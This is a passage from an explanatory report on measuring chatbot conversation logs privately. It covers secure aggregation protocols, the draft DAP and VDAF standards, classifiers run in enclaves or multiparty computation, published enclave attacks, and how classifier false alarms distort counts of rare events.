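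A validity proof cannot show that a label is true. A phone can report 0 for a conversation about suicide, or 1 for a conversation that never took place, and either report would pass. The proof is even weaker when a company submits one count for all its conversations. It could show that company C's count is between 0 and 750,000, but a false count of 25 would pass, just as the true count of 925 would.

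### Finding strings that nobody listed in advance

A list of categories only covers what its makers thought of. A regulator might also want to know which scam link or new drug name is spreading through chatbot conversations, and no list can include every possible string. *Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters* (Boneh, Boyle and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with Poplar, a system that finds every string that more than a chosen number of clients hold.

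The servers build up the strings one bit at a time. They count how many strings begin with 0 and how many with 1, discard any beginning that too few strings share, extend the others by one bit and count again. Suppose ten clients hold three-bit strings: five have 101, three have 011, one has 100 and one has 000. The servers need to find every string held by more than two clients.

| Step | Counts | Beginnings kept |
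|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0: 4, 1: 6 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 00: 1, 01: 3, 10: 6, 11: 0 | 01, 10 |
| 3 | 010: 0, 011: 3, 100: 1, 101: 5 | 011, 101 |

This saves little when strings are three bits long. With 256 bits, there are too many possible strings to count, but the servers only have to extend the few common beginnings.

Each client still sends one message, which contains compressed shares of the whole tree of possible beginnings. Every value in the tree is zero except along the path to the client's own string. The message grows with the length of the string, not with the number of possible strings. The servers also check that no client votes for two strings at once. In earlier protocols, a client could do this undetected if the servers counted only one of the two.

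Boneh and colleagues tested Poplar with 400,000 simulated clients, each holding a 256-bit string, and two servers on opposite sides of the United States. The servers found the 200 most popular strings in 54 minutes and exchanged less than 70 KB per client. Boneh and colleagues estimated that ten million clients would take just over an hour with 20 machines per server.

Poplar reveals a little more than its final result. In the example, the servers learn that somebody's rare string begins with 00, but not whose it is. For conversations, a bigger limitation is that Poplar only matches identical strings, so it counts two people separately if they describe the same scam in different words. Length is also a constraint, since 256 bits is only enough for a web domain of about 40 characters. Poplar is therefore better suited to links, names and standard phrases than to what people typically write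 to a chatbot.

### The draft internet standards

Two draft standards let independent organizations build these designs and connect their systems. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (VDAF; Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography. It includes Prio3, a faster successor to Prio, and Poplar1, which counts the strings that start with a given prefix. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (DAP; Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies the messages that the parties exchange over the web.

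DAP has four roles. The *client* encrypts each of its two shares for a different server and sends both to the *leader* in one *report*. The leader is the server that coordinates the work. It forwards the helper's share to the *helper*, the second server, but cannot read that share. The *collector* requests the result and combines the two servers' sums. One organization can be both the collector and one of the servers.

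Three rules protect individual reports:

- **Minimum batch size.** The servers release no total until they have added up an agreed number of reports. The draft does not set this number, because it depends on the data, but it advises servers to refuse tasks with an obviously unsafe minimum, such as one report.
- **No reuse of reports.** Every report carries a random identifier, and the servers reject any they have seen before. Otherwise, someone could submit a thousand copies of a person's report and see whether the total jumped by a thousand.
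- **One result per batch.** Once the collector has received a total, the servers refuse late reports for that batch. A second total would reveal what the latecomers had added.

The minimum batch size counts reports, not people, so a thousand reports may all come from one user or one deployer. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that servers could check clients' identities and require enough different clients in each batch, but DAP leaves this optional because many applications have no logins.

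The ban on reuse also conflicts with Poplar, which has to count the same reports again for each additional bit. Running the full search requires relaxing the ban, and the draft recommends that every party explicitly agree to this.

Neither standard was finished by late 2026. VDAF belongs to the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), a research body that works alongside the main internet standards organization, the IETF. The document history in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* shows that a final call for comments in June and July 2026 raised no major concerns. The steering group began voting on October 18, and by October 29 three members had voted, all without objections.

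DAP is further behind. According to the IETF's *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, the call for comments on DAP began in September 2025 and ended that December with a request for revisions. The working group had planned to submit the protocol for approval in December 2023. The 20th draft came out on October 21, 2026, and was still held up by VDAF, among other things. Companies are using the drafts anyway, but they may have to update their software when the details change.

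### One server and devices that must stay online

Prio needs a second organization that can be trusted not to collude. Google's researchers looked for ways to use only one server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same canceling masks as the smart-meter protocol. The researchers wanted to train AI models on data that stays on people's phones, which requires adding up lists of millions of numbers, but their method can also add up labels.

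Phones drop out far more often than meters. In the example with three homes, the total came to 81 when home 3 was missing, because it included 70 from masks that home 3 would have cancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by having each phone split its key among the others beforehand, so that a large enough group can reconstruct it. If home 3 drops out, the others send the server their pieces of its key. The server recomputes the leftover masks and subtracts 70 from 81, which gives the correct total of 11 for the two remaining homes.

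This creates a new danger if home 3's report of 35 was only late, because the server can now remove its mask. Adding 70 gives 105, which wraps to 5, the home's exact reading. Each device therefore adds a second random mask and splits that among the others as well. The others help the server remove only this second mask if the device stayed, and reveal only the key to the masks it shared with others if it left, so the server never gets both for the same device.

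The messages are fairly compact. With 1,024 users who each submit about a million 16-bit numbers, every user sends 1.73 times as much data as without protection. With 16,384 users and lists 16 times as long, the ratio is 1.98. Time is a bigger problem than message size, because devices have to exchange keys, distribute pieces of them, send their masked values and help remove the masks. Protection against a cheating server requires one more round. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* notes that each device's work in the original protocol also grows in proportion to the number of participants.

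All this requires the devices to wait for one another. If ten phones become available each second, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and the first may have gone offline by then. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Willow* to explain why they wanted each phone to send a single message whenever it is ready.

### Google's one-message protocol

On May 27, 2026, Google announced a system that works this way. Gascón and Raykova (2026) describe it in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* as a combination of encryption, committees of phones and enclaves. They don't name the underlying protocol, but their description closely matches Willow, which they helped write.

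Each phone encrypts its list of numbers under its own key. When the server adds up the encrypted lists, it gets an encryption of the total under the sum of the keys. To decrypt the total, the server needs help from a small committee of phones that hold pieces of the required information. They decrypt it with random noise already added, so the server never sees the exact total. Each phone serves on a committee only occasionally, and phones not on the committee can go offline after sending their message.

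The server runs publicly available code inside an enclave, with attestation. Gascón and Raykova acknowledge that researchers regularly find new ways to extract information from enclaves. Someone who broke into this one would find only encrypted lists and protected totals, so the privacy of the phones' data does not depend on the hardware alone.

In Willow's tests, a phone with a list of 100,000 numbers uploaded less than 500 KB, or under five bytes per number. The server spent 407 milliseconds on each phone, so a million phones would take about 113 hours of computing, which a company can divide among many machines. The committee's work does not depend on the length of the lists. In *WillowFold*, a follow-up, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) try to further reduce the work in the committee's checks.

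The committee requires another form of the non-collusion assumption, because Willow is private only if fewer than half of the members cooperate with the server. Bell-Clark and colleagues used 100 members in their experiments but left open how to select them. A company that filled most of the seats with fake phones could decrypt whatever it wanted, much as a utility could use ghost meters. A company whose chatbot runs on millions of phones can form a committee from them, but three deployers cannot form one, so two independent servers suit them better. Willow can also replace the committee with a single second server, which would do much less work than the second server in Prio.

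### Where secure aggregation is in use

| Use | What it counts | Who adds up the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 exposure notifications | How well the warnings worked | ISRG and the US National Cancer Institute, among others | In production from 2020, more than 12 billion metrics |
| Firefox | Page visits and other browser statistics | ISRG and Mozilla | In production in July 2026 |
| Android SafetyCore | How well phones detect unwanted content | Google's server, with committees of phones | Announced in May 2026 |

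During the pandemic, Apple and Google built a system into their phones that warned people who had been near somebody with COVID-19. Health authorities wanted to know how well the warnings worked without finding out who had received one. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), an American nonprofit, built a Prio service for this with Apple, Google, the National Cancer Institute and the research organization MITRE. ISRG put it into production by the end of 2020 and later processed more than 12 billion metrics.

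The system required work beyond the cryptography. In *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, Geoghegan (2022) explains that the partners put the two servers on different clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that no single provider could reassemble the data. As a result, a program on one cloud needed four exchanges of credentials to fetch a file from the other, and a mistake in any of them could have undermined the privacy the cryptography was meant to provide. Testing was also awkward because a complete test involved at least three organizations and a corrupted share looks exactly like a good one.

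In ISRG's next service, Divvi Up, ISRG runs one server and the participating organization runs the other. Firefox sends one share to ISRG and the other to Mozilla, which also combines the two sums (Pitman, 2023, *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*). Mozilla's rules forbid it to collect anything that could reveal which websites a person visits. Its *Data Collection* policy lists DAP with Prio as a permitted way to gather sensitive statistics.

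By July 2026, Divvi Up had processed over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, with peaks above 450 million a week (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026, *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*). A client now needs less than a millisecond to prepare a report, even in a mobile browser. If each of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users submitted one report a week, the load would be less than twice Divvi Up's peak, so computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle for chatbots.

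Android SafetyCore is the closest parallel to chatbot logs. It is a system service that helps apps detect unwanted content on the phone itself. Its engineers want to know how often its warnings are right without seeing the content that triggered them. Google said in May that it planned to use the one-message protocol in SafetyCore. It had already used two earlier generations of secure aggregation at scale, but they were limited because phones had to stay online.

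### Who would submit, run and pay

Jones and Geoghegan say the hardest barrier to deployment was finding an independent party willing to run the second server, more than any technical problem. The same would probably be true for chatbot logs.

In the example with the three deployers, companies A, B and C are the clients. They could submit one count each or one report per conversation. With separate reports, a validity proof limits each conversation's value to 0 or 1. The collector receives the number of reports along with the result, so the regulator gets the total of 1,000,000 conversations without a second calculation. But unless a relay hides the senders, the leader can see where the reports come from and can tell that company B has only 50,000 conversations. The proofs also don't stop a company from leaving conversations out.

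If users hold the logs, their devices are the clients, as in Firefox. A developer that holds all the logs has less to gain. It could spread them over several of its own servers, so an intruder would have to break into all of them, but outsiders would have no more reason to believe the total.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest several pairs of operators, including a company and an outside auditor, a company and a nonprofit, and an app store and an app's developer. For the three deployers, a nonprofit such as ISRG could be the leader and a university the helper.

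| Party | Role | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Companies A, B and C | Clients | Their own labels and whatever the regulator publishes |
| Nonprofit | Leader | Random-looking shares, and how many reports each company sends |
| University | Helper | Random-looking shares, and how many reports it adds up |
| Regulator | Collector | 1,200 labeled conversations out of 1,000,000 |

The regulator could also run one of the servers. Company A would be a poor choice because it could falsify the total, although the other server would still keep B's and C's labels hidden from it. Prio, Poplar and DAP protect privacy if one server is honest, but they guarantee a correct total only if both are. If server 1 in the original example had announced 269 instead of 769, the total would have been 700 instead of 1,200, and the protocol would not have detected the change. Boneh and colleagues considered this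 a minor risk because the organizations that run such servers usually gain nothing from a wrong total. That assumption is sensible for a browser maker studying its own crashes, but a company whose safety record is under review would benefit from a lower total.

The servers' independence also depends on who pays their operators. Mozilla wants Firefox's statistics and runs one of the servers itself. With chatbots, the regulator wants the statistics, but the companies may prefer that nobody has them. If a company paid the operators directly, it could threaten to switch to others. The regulator could avoid this by paying them from its own budget or from a fee charged to all deployers. The two operators' costs need not be equal, since DAP gives most of the work to the leader. But Bell-Clark and colleagues point out that in Prio-type systems, both servers must receive and process data for every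 input, so the second operator needs considerable resources as well as a good reputation.

Clients cannot detect collusion between the two operators. Collusion can also expose old reports if the servers keep the shares after adding them up. Shares can be combined even if the operators don't intend it. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that if both servers store unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, that company can reassemble the data. A court could also obtain the data by ordering both operators to hand over their shares. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh therefore suggest placing servers in different countries, though a national regulator may be reluctant to send data about its citizens abroad.

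If one operator refuses to take part, there is no result, because the other's 769 is just a random-looking number. A university that withdrew in December could make a year's count unrecoverable unless the companies still had their labels and could submit them to a replacement. Adding servers to Prio does not solve this. With three, all three would have to collude to expose a report, but any one could block the total. A different form of secret sharing lets any two of three servers produce the result, so one can drop out, but any two could also expose every report.

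## Turning free text into labels that can be counted

A utility can add up smart meter readings directly, but a chatbot conversation is text that something has to read and label before anyone can count it. The aggregation servers in the previous section started with existing labels. Creating those labels poses a greater privacy risk than aggregating them, because it requires access to the whole conversation.

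The reader is usually a *classifier*, a program that takes a text and returns a category. It may be a small model trained for one task, or a general language model given the text and a question such as "Does the user show signs of suicidal intent?" The classifier can run in four places. The last column of the table gives rough estimates, explained below, and uses "GPU" to mean the type of chip that runs most AI models.

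| Where the classifier runs | Who can read the text | What the privacy or the label depends on | Practical model size | One million labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the log holder, unencrypted | The log holder | The log holder's honesty and security | Any | 75 minutes on one GPU (small model) |
| On the user's device | Only the user | Unaltered software on the device | Small | Computing time and battery on each device |
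| In an enclave | Nobody, unless someone breaks the enclave | The chip's maker and the chip's defenses | 4 billion parameters in Google's system | About 12 days on one machine (3–4 billion parameters) |
| In a multiparty computation | Nobody, unless the servers collude | Non-collusion | 0.1 billion parameters, or up to 13 billion in experiments | 62 days on two GPUs and about $1.4 million (small model) |

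### At the log holder or on the device

A log holder that stores readable text can run any classifier on it without showing the conversations to a new party. This takes little compute. *EncFormer* (2026) reports that BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter language model often used for classification, takes about 4.5 milliseconds per text on one GPU. At that speed, a million texts take 75 minutes. A developer could run a far larger classifier, since it has already run a large model on every conversation to produce the replies. But outsiders have to take the labels on trust. If the three deployers each label their own logs, they also need to agree on one classifier so that their counts are comparable.

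Labeling on the device suits user-held logs and keeps the text on the phone. Android SafetyCore already checks content this way. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the small models that fit on a device limit the quality of the labels, and that running them can slow the device down. Larger models can be very slow. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a laptop without a separate GPU took close to an hour to write 128 tokens (words or parts of words) with a 32-billion-parameter model. A label may be only one token long, but the laptop still has to process the whole conversation first.

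The owner also controls the device, so an altered phone can skip the classifier and report 0 for everything.

### Google's labels from inside an enclave

In October 2025 Google announced a system called "provably private insights," which labels text in an enclave. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses it in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech. The developers wanted to know whether people were recording business meetings, reminders or notes to themselves. The system takes a subset of transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Like chatbot conversations, these transcripts are sensitive free text that needs a label.

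As Cheu and colleagues explain, a transcript goes through five steps:

1. The phone fetches an encryption key from a *key service*, which itself runs in an enclave. It checks that the key service's program appears in a *transparency log*, a public record that is hard to alter unnoticed.
2. The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches an *access policy*. This lists the programs that may process the transcript, the privacy settings they must use and how many results it may contribute to. The policy also has to appear in the transparency log, so Google cannot show the public one policy and give a particular phone another.
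3. The key service releases the decryption key only to programs that match the policy and prove by attestation that they are running in enclaves.
4. Inside one of these enclaves, Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, reads the transcript and assigns it a topic. It reads one upload at a time, and the software resets it afterwards so that nothing carries over to the next.
5. The enclaves count the topics, add noise and release only the resulting histogram.

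The key service also records which uploads the system has already used. It stores this record with the decryption keys, so if Google erased the record to reuse old uploads, it would lose the keys as well. The phone only has to check one enclave, because the key service checks the others. The phone can then go offline, unlike the phones in Google's older aggregation protocols.

Anyone can rebuild the programs from Google's published code and compare them with the entries in the log. This lets outsiders confirm that the policy requires noise in every published histogram, but not which question Gemma answered. Google supplies the question and the model's parameters when the program runs, and the access policy deliberately fixes neither, because the noise protects each transcript whatever the question. An analyst who asks about one particular person still gets only a noisy count.

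That flexibility doesn't harm privacy, but it is a problem for oversight. A company could ask a narrower question about suicidal intent, get a lower count and still pass every check. A regulator would need a policy that also names the model and the exact wording of the question, and proof that the company ran the agreed classifier.

The two accounts differ on what the noise protects. Lagzdin and Ramage report an epsilon of 1 for each user, while Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate privacy unit. Both can be right if each phone uploads only once in the period the histogram covers. To cover users who upload more often, Cheu and colleagues planned to regroup uploads by user inside the enclaves.

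### Why the enclave models are small

A Google engineer presented the system again on June 2, 2026 (Tandon, 2026, *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*). According to the slides, Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, the system still used Gemma 3 4B and still ran only on CPUs (general-purpose processors). It handled on the order of 100,000 inputs in a batch. Tandon gives speed and memory as the main obstacles to using models with more than 20 billion parameters.

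The enclave itself causes little of the slowdown. In *SpliTEE* (2026), models of 3 to 4 billion parameters ran about 14 times slower in an Intel enclave than on an unprotected GPU, but they also ran 13 times slower on an unprotected CPU. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which enclave protection added less than 7% overhead. In the *SpliTEE* test, generating 800 tokens in the enclave took almost 83 seconds. At that rate, a ten-token label would take roughly one second, and a million labels would take about 12 days on one machine. Long conversations would take longer because the model also has to read them.

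Google hopes to speed up labeling with protected NVIDIA GPUs or its own AI chips, called TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that already runs its large Gemini models on protected TPUs. An outside auditor had reviewed the design by launch, but Google had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Using TPUs would also change whom users have to trust. Cheu and colleagues assume that the hardware's maker and the operator are independent and do not collude. AMD makes the processors in Recorder's system, but with TPUs Google would be vouching for its own hardware.

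### Side channels, fake uploads and broken enclaves

Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet protect against *side channels*, the traces a computation leaves outside its encrypted memory. These include the length of the encrypted data, the time a program takes and its pattern of memory reads. For example, an operator might recognize an unusually long transcript by its size.

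The access policy also cannot stop fake uploads. Google could surround one real transcript with invented ones, much as a utility could use ghost meters. The noise would still hide the real transcript's label, but the fakes could distort the statistics. For example, a company could lower its reported rate of suicidal conversations by adding thousands of invented harmless ones.

Attacks on the enclaves themselves are more serious. Some require physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers showed that a device attached to a modern server's memory could expose data from enclaves. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no countermeasures, because its enclave technology was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor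 and colleagues, September 2026) presented a cheap device that makes a server keep using outdated memory contents. The device can interfere with protected machines on both companies' chips and can forge attestations on Intel's.

Other attacks need only software, provided that the attacker controls the host machine:

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first chips with this type of enclave. Such a chip can appear fully updated and still be insecure.
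- *Mior* (2026) demonstrates that a malicious host can read and change an enclave's memory, or forge its attestation, on SEV-SNP, the AMD technology that Recorder's system uses.
- *SKYFALL* shows another way to extract data from the same type of enclave. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered both attacks in November.

These attacks are research demonstrations and don't show that any operator has spied on its users. But they weaken the enclave's guarantee against the operator, the party it is supposed to keep out. The operator has full control of the server, which an outside hacker or a curious employee rarely has. Updates may fix some of the software flaws, but users depend on the physical security of the operator's own data center to prevent physical attacks.

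A forged attestation can do more damage than a leak from one machine, because the key service might then release decryption keys to a program running outside any enclave. The transparency log would not reveal this, since it lists only the programs that should be running. The key service deletes old keys, which limits what a later break-in could expose, but outsiders cannot verify that it deletes them on time.

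A labeling enclave has to decrypt the data, unlike the enclave in Google's one-message protocol, so anyone who breaks into it can read the conversations. Lagzdin and Ramage therefore make their promise "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs" (TEE is the technical name for an enclave).

### Running the classifier on hidden text

Multiparty computation can label text without special hardware. The log holder or the user's device splits the text into shares, and two servers run the classifier on them together. The label also comes out as two shares. Each server can add its share directly to its running total, so nobody sees how any one conversation was labeled.

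The difficulty is the amount of arithmetic. Each server can add shares alone, and if the model's parameters are public, it can multiply its shares by them alone too. Multiplying two hidden numbers requires preparation. Suppose the servers hold shares of 6 and 7. A third party, the *dealer*, has already given them shares of two random numbers, 3 and 5, and of their product, 15. The servers reveal the differences 6 − 3 = 3 and 7 − 5 = 2, which give nothing away because the random numbers are secret. They can then compute shares of

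$$15 + 3 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 3 + 3 \cdot 2 = 42,$$

which is the product of 6 and 7. In this sum, 15 and the second factors in $3 \cdot 5$ and $2 \cdot 3$ are the dealer's hidden numbers, and everything else is public. Each set of random numbers works only once, since reusing it would reveal how two hidden values are related.

Language models also contain many steps that depend on whether a number is above or below a threshold. These are harder still, because a server's share, such as 7,312, doesn't reveal whether the hidden number is large or small. In the fastest systems, the dealer prepares large keys, also usable only once, that let the servers make these comparisons with few messages.

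Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, tested a system of this kind with one GPU for each server. BERT-base took 5.3 seconds to process a text of 512 tokens, or a little under 400 words, and each server sent about 6.3 GB of data. Ma and colleagues measured 13.7 GB of keys for a text a quarter as long. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, found that key storage grows at least in proportion to length, which suggests at least 55 GB for 512 tokens. They also give cloud prices of roughly $0.001 per second for a GPU server and $0.02 per GB for data transfer. Together, these figures give an estimate for one million conversations:

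| | Per conversation | One million conversations | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing on two servers | 5.3 seconds | 62 days | $11,000 |
| Data between the servers | 12.65 GB | 12.65 million GB | $253,000 |
| Keys from the dealer | 55 GB | 55 million GB | $1,100,000 |
| Total | | | About $1.4 million |

With 62 pairs of servers, the job would take a day, but the bill would stay the same. The estimate leaves out the rent for a fast private connection and prices computing on an older GPU than the one in the test. Neither changes the main result that moving data costs far more than computing.

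Putting the servers farther apart would slow the work down. Ma and colleagues estimate that a 128-token text, which took 1.1 seconds in their test, would take about 10 seconds over a long-distance connection. Processing many texts at once makes up much of the lost time. Huang and colleagues labeled batches of 128 such texts with an older type of protocol, which needs more messages but no large keys. They estimate that it would label 0.14 texts per second over a long-distance connection, or a million texts in 83 days. This type of protocol often costs less because it moves less data in total, so multiparty computation could cost less than $1.4 million.

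Labeling a random sample of 10,000 conversations would be cheaper, taking about 15 hours and costing around $14,000. If 10% of all conversations were about medicine, the sample would give that share to within about 0.6 percentage points. But it would contain only about ten conversations from a category that makes up 0.1% of all conversations, too few for a reliable estimate.

### Larger models and longer conversations

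Larger classifiers quickly become impractical. Ma and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, which needed 10.6 seconds and 160 GB of keys to process 64 tokens, about 50 words. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run language models on hidden data. The largest model run with conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024, while the largest ordinary models have more than a trillion. The multiparty systems examined in detail took between 23 seconds and 14 minutes per token for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project about two minutes to more than two hours per token. These figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because only one of the 1,891 pairs was directly comparable.

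Long conversations increase the computing time. *FESC* (2026) reports that classifying an encrypted document of 2,048 tokens took 77 minutes on one GPU, even with a model designed for long texts. At that rate, a million documents would take about 147 years of GPU time.

Das and colleagues also found that 55 of the 62 systems protect only against honest-but-curious parties and four protect against malicious ones. A company under review should therefore not run either server.

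Merbaum and colleagues instead have the client hide its numbers with random masks, send the large multiplications to an untrusted server and remove the masks from the results. The client does the lighter steps itself. The server does almost no extra work, but the client has to exchange messages with it for each large multiplication, so a phone on a mobile network would spend most of its time waiting.

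The method works better inside a data center, where a GPU in an enclave could pass the heavy arithmetic to ordinary GPUs nearby. In a test of this setup with a 72-billion-parameter model, the trusted side spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token, not counting the time spent preparing the masks. This could allow enclaves to use much larger classifiers. But the text would still be readable on the trusted GPU, so a broken enclave could still expose it.

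### When the classifier is wrong

When an event is rare, even an accurate classifier can make more mistakes than there are real cases. Suppose that 0.1% of a million conversations show suicidal intent, and that the classifier catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm for 1% of the others. It would flag 900 real cases and 9,990 false ones.

| | Conversations | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
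| Real cases | 1,000 | 900 |
| All others | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

The measured rate is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate, and only about one flagged conversation in twelve is a real case. OpenAI's comparison with testing for a rare disease refers to this effect. The three deployers could not have measured 0.12% with this classifier, because it would flag about 1% of conversations even if no user were in danger.

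If the error rates are known, a simple formula corrects the result. Write $m$ for the measured rate, $s$ for the share of real cases that the classifier catches, $f$ for the false-alarm rate and $p$ for the true rate. Then $m = sp + f(1-p)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

In the example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%.

The correction needs an accurate estimate of $f$. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1.1%, but the analyst believes it is 1%. The classifier flags 11,889 conversations, and the formula gives (0.011889 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about 0.21%, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point doubles the estimate. If the false-alarm rate is actually 0.9%, the formula gives about −0.01%, which is impossible. An error in $s$ matters much less. If the classifier catches 80% of real cases instead of 90%, the corrected estimate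 falls from 0.1% to 0.09%.

The noise from differential privacy is much smaller. In the regulator's example, it typically changed the count by about ten conversations in either direction, while the extra tenth of a point added 999 false alarms.

Comparisons between companies are just as easily distorted. Suppose companies A and B have the same true rate of 0.1%, but B's users write more fiction, so the classifier falsely flags 2% of their harmless conversations, compared with 1% at A. The measured rates would be 1.09% for A and 2.09% for B, making B look about twice as dangerous.

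### Finding errors in text that nobody may read

A company that can read its logs can easily correct for false alarms. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from the 10,890 flagged and find about 83 real cases. At that rate, about 900 of all the flagged conversations are real cases, with a margin of error of roughly 190. The reviewers don't need to know the false-alarm rate, but they still need another method to estimate how many cases the classifier missed.

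Private labeling rules out this check. If the classifier runs in an enclave or a multiparty computation, the analyst sees only the total of 10,890 and can't tell how many of the flagged conversations are real cases. A change in how people write can also raise the false-alarm rate without anyone noticing. If a song about suicide becomes popular and users ask about its lyrics, the count may rise even though no more people are in danger.

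One substitute is a *test set* of conversations with known labels, which people have written for the purpose or have permission to read. The analyst runs the test set through the classifier and counts the mistakes. For rare events, the test set has to be very large. With 10,000 harmless conversations, the margin of error for the false-alarm rate is about 0.2 percentage points, twice the true rate in the example. Matching the precision that reviewers get from 1,000 flagged conversations would take about 1.2 million harmless ones.

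The test conversations also have to resemble real ones. Lagzdin and Ramage warn that synthetic data may not reflect how people use a product. A test set without song lyrics, crime fiction or remarks like "this homework is killing me" would make the false-alarm rate look too low.

The analyst should also test the classifier inside the multiparty computation, because it rounds numbers differently from ordinary software. Ma and colleagues found that this changed accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points on standard tests. That is too small to matter for most purposes, but in the example, increasing the false-alarm rate by just 0.1 points is enough to double the estimate.

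Consented samples avoid the problem of realism because they are real conversations that users have agreed to let reviewers read. The reviewers check the ones that the classifier flags. It flags about 1.09% of conversations, so volunteers would have to contribute around 92,000 to provide 1,000 flagged ones. This is much easier than writing 1.2 million test conversations, but volunteers may differ from other users, as Nicholas warned about donated chat histories. People in a crisis may be especially reluctant to share what they wrote.

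The private system can help detect such a difference by publishing one measured rate for the volunteers and another for everyone else, without revealing any conversation. If the volunteers' rate is 1.1% and the others' is 1.6%, the analyst knows that corrections based on the volunteers may not apply to the rest. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because a group with fewer real cases and more false alarms can have the same measured rate.

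## Where the smart-meter assumptions fail for conversations

Of the six assumptions behind the smart-meter protocols, only the first, a known range of values, carries over to chatbot conversations without much trouble. Conversations have no such range, but a classifier can label each one 0 or 1. The total for a million conversations then cannot exceed a million, and a validity proof stops anyone from submitting a 50. But the labels are less accurate than a certified meter's readings. The classifier in the earlier example raised eleven false alarms for every real case it caught.

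The other five assumptions fail at least in part. Most of these failures are unrelated to how the servers add, so a stronger addition protocol would not fix them.

### A single label can do harm

Exact totals were acceptable for smart meters because revealing a single reading does little harm, although Buescher and colleagues showed that a full day of totals can still expose an individual household.

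One chatbot message can reveal much more than one smart-meter reading. To study tracking on 20 popular chatbots for *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into each one. That prompt combines a health matter with a hint about the user's location. Other messages may describe a crime. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 12.7% of respondents had asked ChatGPT for legal guidance.

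A published total contains only a count of labels, not the text of any conversation. But a label such as "signs of suicidal intent" may be what the user wants to hide. An exact total that exposes one label may therefore reveal the user's whole secret, whereas a household loses very little privacy if an exact total exposes one meter reading.

To exploit such a leak, an observer must know whose conversation is in the total. Companies other than the log holder often have that information. Jazlan and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 chatbots sent information to at least one third party, such as an advertising or analytics firm. Fifteen sent a web address or identifier for the specific conversation, and several sent the user's name or email address. Three sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors do on a website. The test used a single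 prompt in one browser, and the chatbots' private modes reduced the tracking substantially. Still, the results show that outsiders can hold a record of who was chatting and when, which the attacks described below require.

### Other people's secrets

A smart meter's readings concern one household, but a person's private information can appear in conversations between other people. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an invented example. Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of the children and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. If a company deletes all of Alice's messages, Bob's messages still reveal her secret. Even if it deletes the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, the divorce is still mentioned in Bob's conversation with Charlie, which Alice took no part in.

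They also found a real case in the emails of the energy company Enron. An employee had sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. His wife did not work at Enron, but her number became part of a collection of company emails that researchers still use.

Chatbot users have many opportunities to disclose other people's information. A man who asks how to comfort his sister after a miscarriage tells the log holder about her health. She may never have used a chatbot, in which case she has no account to delete or setting to switch off. If the privacy unit is everything one user wrote, it covers her brother's messages but not what her mother or a friend typed about the same event. Brown and colleagues conclude that individual users cannot properly consent to the use of such text, since everyone who shares a secret would have to agree.

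Their argument concerns the training of language models, which can repeat passages from their training data word for word. It is weaker for counts over broad categories, because a count cannot reproduce what someone wrote. The sister loses little privacy if her brother's question adds 1 to a national total of questions about reproductive health.

The objection is stronger for systems that publish text. Poplar reveals every string that more than a chosen number of clients hold, so it protects only secrets that few people know. Brown and colleagues argue that no number of holders makes information safe to publish. For example, more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before the public heard of them. Similarly, if 50 employees pasted the same confidential project name into a chatbot, a threshold of 40 would not protect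 the name.

### When almost nobody has the label

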